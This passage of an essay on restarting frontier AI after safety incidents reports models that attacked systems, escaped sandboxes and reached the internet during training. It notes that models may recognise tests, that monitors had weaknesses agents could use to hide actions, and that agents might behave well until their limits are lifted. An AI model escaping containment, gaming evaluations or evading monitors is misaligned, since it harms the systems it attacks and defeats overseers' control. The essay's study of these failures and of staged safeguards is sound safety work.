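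A rough calculation shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose a repaired model passes *n* tests without a failure, recognises a fraction *r* of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only *n* × (1 − *r*) of the tests then carry any information about its behaviour elsewhere. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the real failure rate is below about

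3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*))

With 300 tests, that limit is 1 per cent if the model recognises none of them and 5 per cent if it recognises 80 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, only three tests are informative and the developer has learned almost nothing. The developer also has to estimate *r*, and a model may recognise a test without saying so.

OpenAI's evidence for Astra, a model it released in September, is open to this doubt. The company built decoy tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the July attack, and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but it might reflect a real change in what Astra is inclined to do, greater skill at spotting decoys, or both. OpenAI says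 the figures apply only to the test conditions.

Anthropic's incidents involved the opposite mistake. Its models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and when they found signs that the internet was real, they may have explained the signs away and kept attacking. A model that takes more risks when it believes it is in an exercise becomes dangerous if that belief is wrong. Anthropic therefore now advises testers to give the instruction "You should not access the internet" rather than state "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.

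Anthropic has acknowledged that its routine pre-release audits did not detect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the same behaviour, including a faulty task that cannot be solved within the rules.

Some evidence depends less on what the model believes. For example, OpenAI replayed the July attack through its new monitors, and the recorded behaviour can't change in response to the test. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped. But the replay tests only the monitors, not the model.

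Anthropic tested its diagnosis by reproducing the suspected cause. It trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating had been possible, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not go nearly as far. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't claim it was the only cause. Because the tests were simulated, the public models could have recognised them and behaved better than they would in real use.

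### Restarting in stages

No test before the restart can settle whether the system is safe, so some of the evidence has to come from real work, under limits that keep the harm from a mistake small. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages, which are research in a sandbox, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies most on barriers and monitoring in the first stage, when it knows least about the model, and more on the model's own behaviour later.

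OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes to require structured safety documents before training continues, and these should in time become full safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. One benefit of a safety case is that people can see which assumption has failed. Before the September incident, OpenAI's case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. Both assumptions were wrong, though the monitors did catch the agent of 20 September.

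A sector could restart in a similar way. In an invented example, AI agents at many banks normally pay 1 million invoices a day, and a fault in their shared model makes them pay one in 1,000 wrongly.

| Stage | What the agents may do | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare payments, which people or simple fixed rules then approve | Engineers can explain the fault, and the prepared payments are correct |
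| 2 | Pay 1 per cent of invoices, up to $1,000 each | 10,000 payments without the old fault |
| 3 | Pay 10 per cent of invoices, with the same limit | 300,000 payments without a new fault |
| 4 | Work normally, under permanent limits | |

Stage 2 takes one day. If the old fault were still there, it would cause about ten wrong payments, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. The likely loss is at most about $10,000. Detecting a rarer fault, perhaps one that the repair introduced, takes more payments. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one payment in 100,000 is wrong, the banks need about 300,000 payments without an error, which would take 30 days at stage 2 but three days at stage 3.

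These calculations assume that faults appear at random. An agent that behaves well until its limits are lifted, or one that fails only in a market panic, would pass every stage. The permanent limits in stage 4 and OpenAI's continuing ban on internet access are meant to guard against such agents.

On the morning of 24 August 2015, fund prices collapsed partly because the funds were trading while the shares inside them were not. Banks could have a similar problem if the agents that pay invoices restart before the agents that check for fraud. Systems that depend on one another should therefore restart together at a low limit, which should then be raised for all of them together.

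### Who decides

On an exchange, a rule set in advance determines when a market-wide halt ends, whereas at OpenAI people make that decision. Under the 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations on safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. The people who decide therefore also bear the losses from each further day of delay. They know the system best, but they have a reason to find the evidence for reopening sufficient.

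Outside checks have been incomplete so far. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, three weeks after training resumed.

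Competition adds to the pressure on a company that stops alone. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the added safety from cutting data centres off from the internet would justify the burden on a company acting alone. OpenAI has since cut its training off from the internet anyway, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to pause again.

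A sector-wide halt would remove that disadvantage, since rivals would have stopped too. But it would also stop many firms whose systems work, and they should not have to wait for another firm's repair. The restart could therefore follow two rules. For firms not linked to the fault, the halt would lapse after a fixed time, perhaps a day, unless the regulator renewed it and gave reasons. The suspect model would stay off until its developer had explained the fault, an outside evaluator had repeated the key tests, and the regulator had approved the first stage of the restart.

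If the developer can't find the cause, it could offer a version of the model from before the fault appeared, or ask to run the current one without the access that made the fault dangerous. The regulator could allow either without proof of a repair, but only at the lowest limit, and each bank would still choose whether to reconnect.
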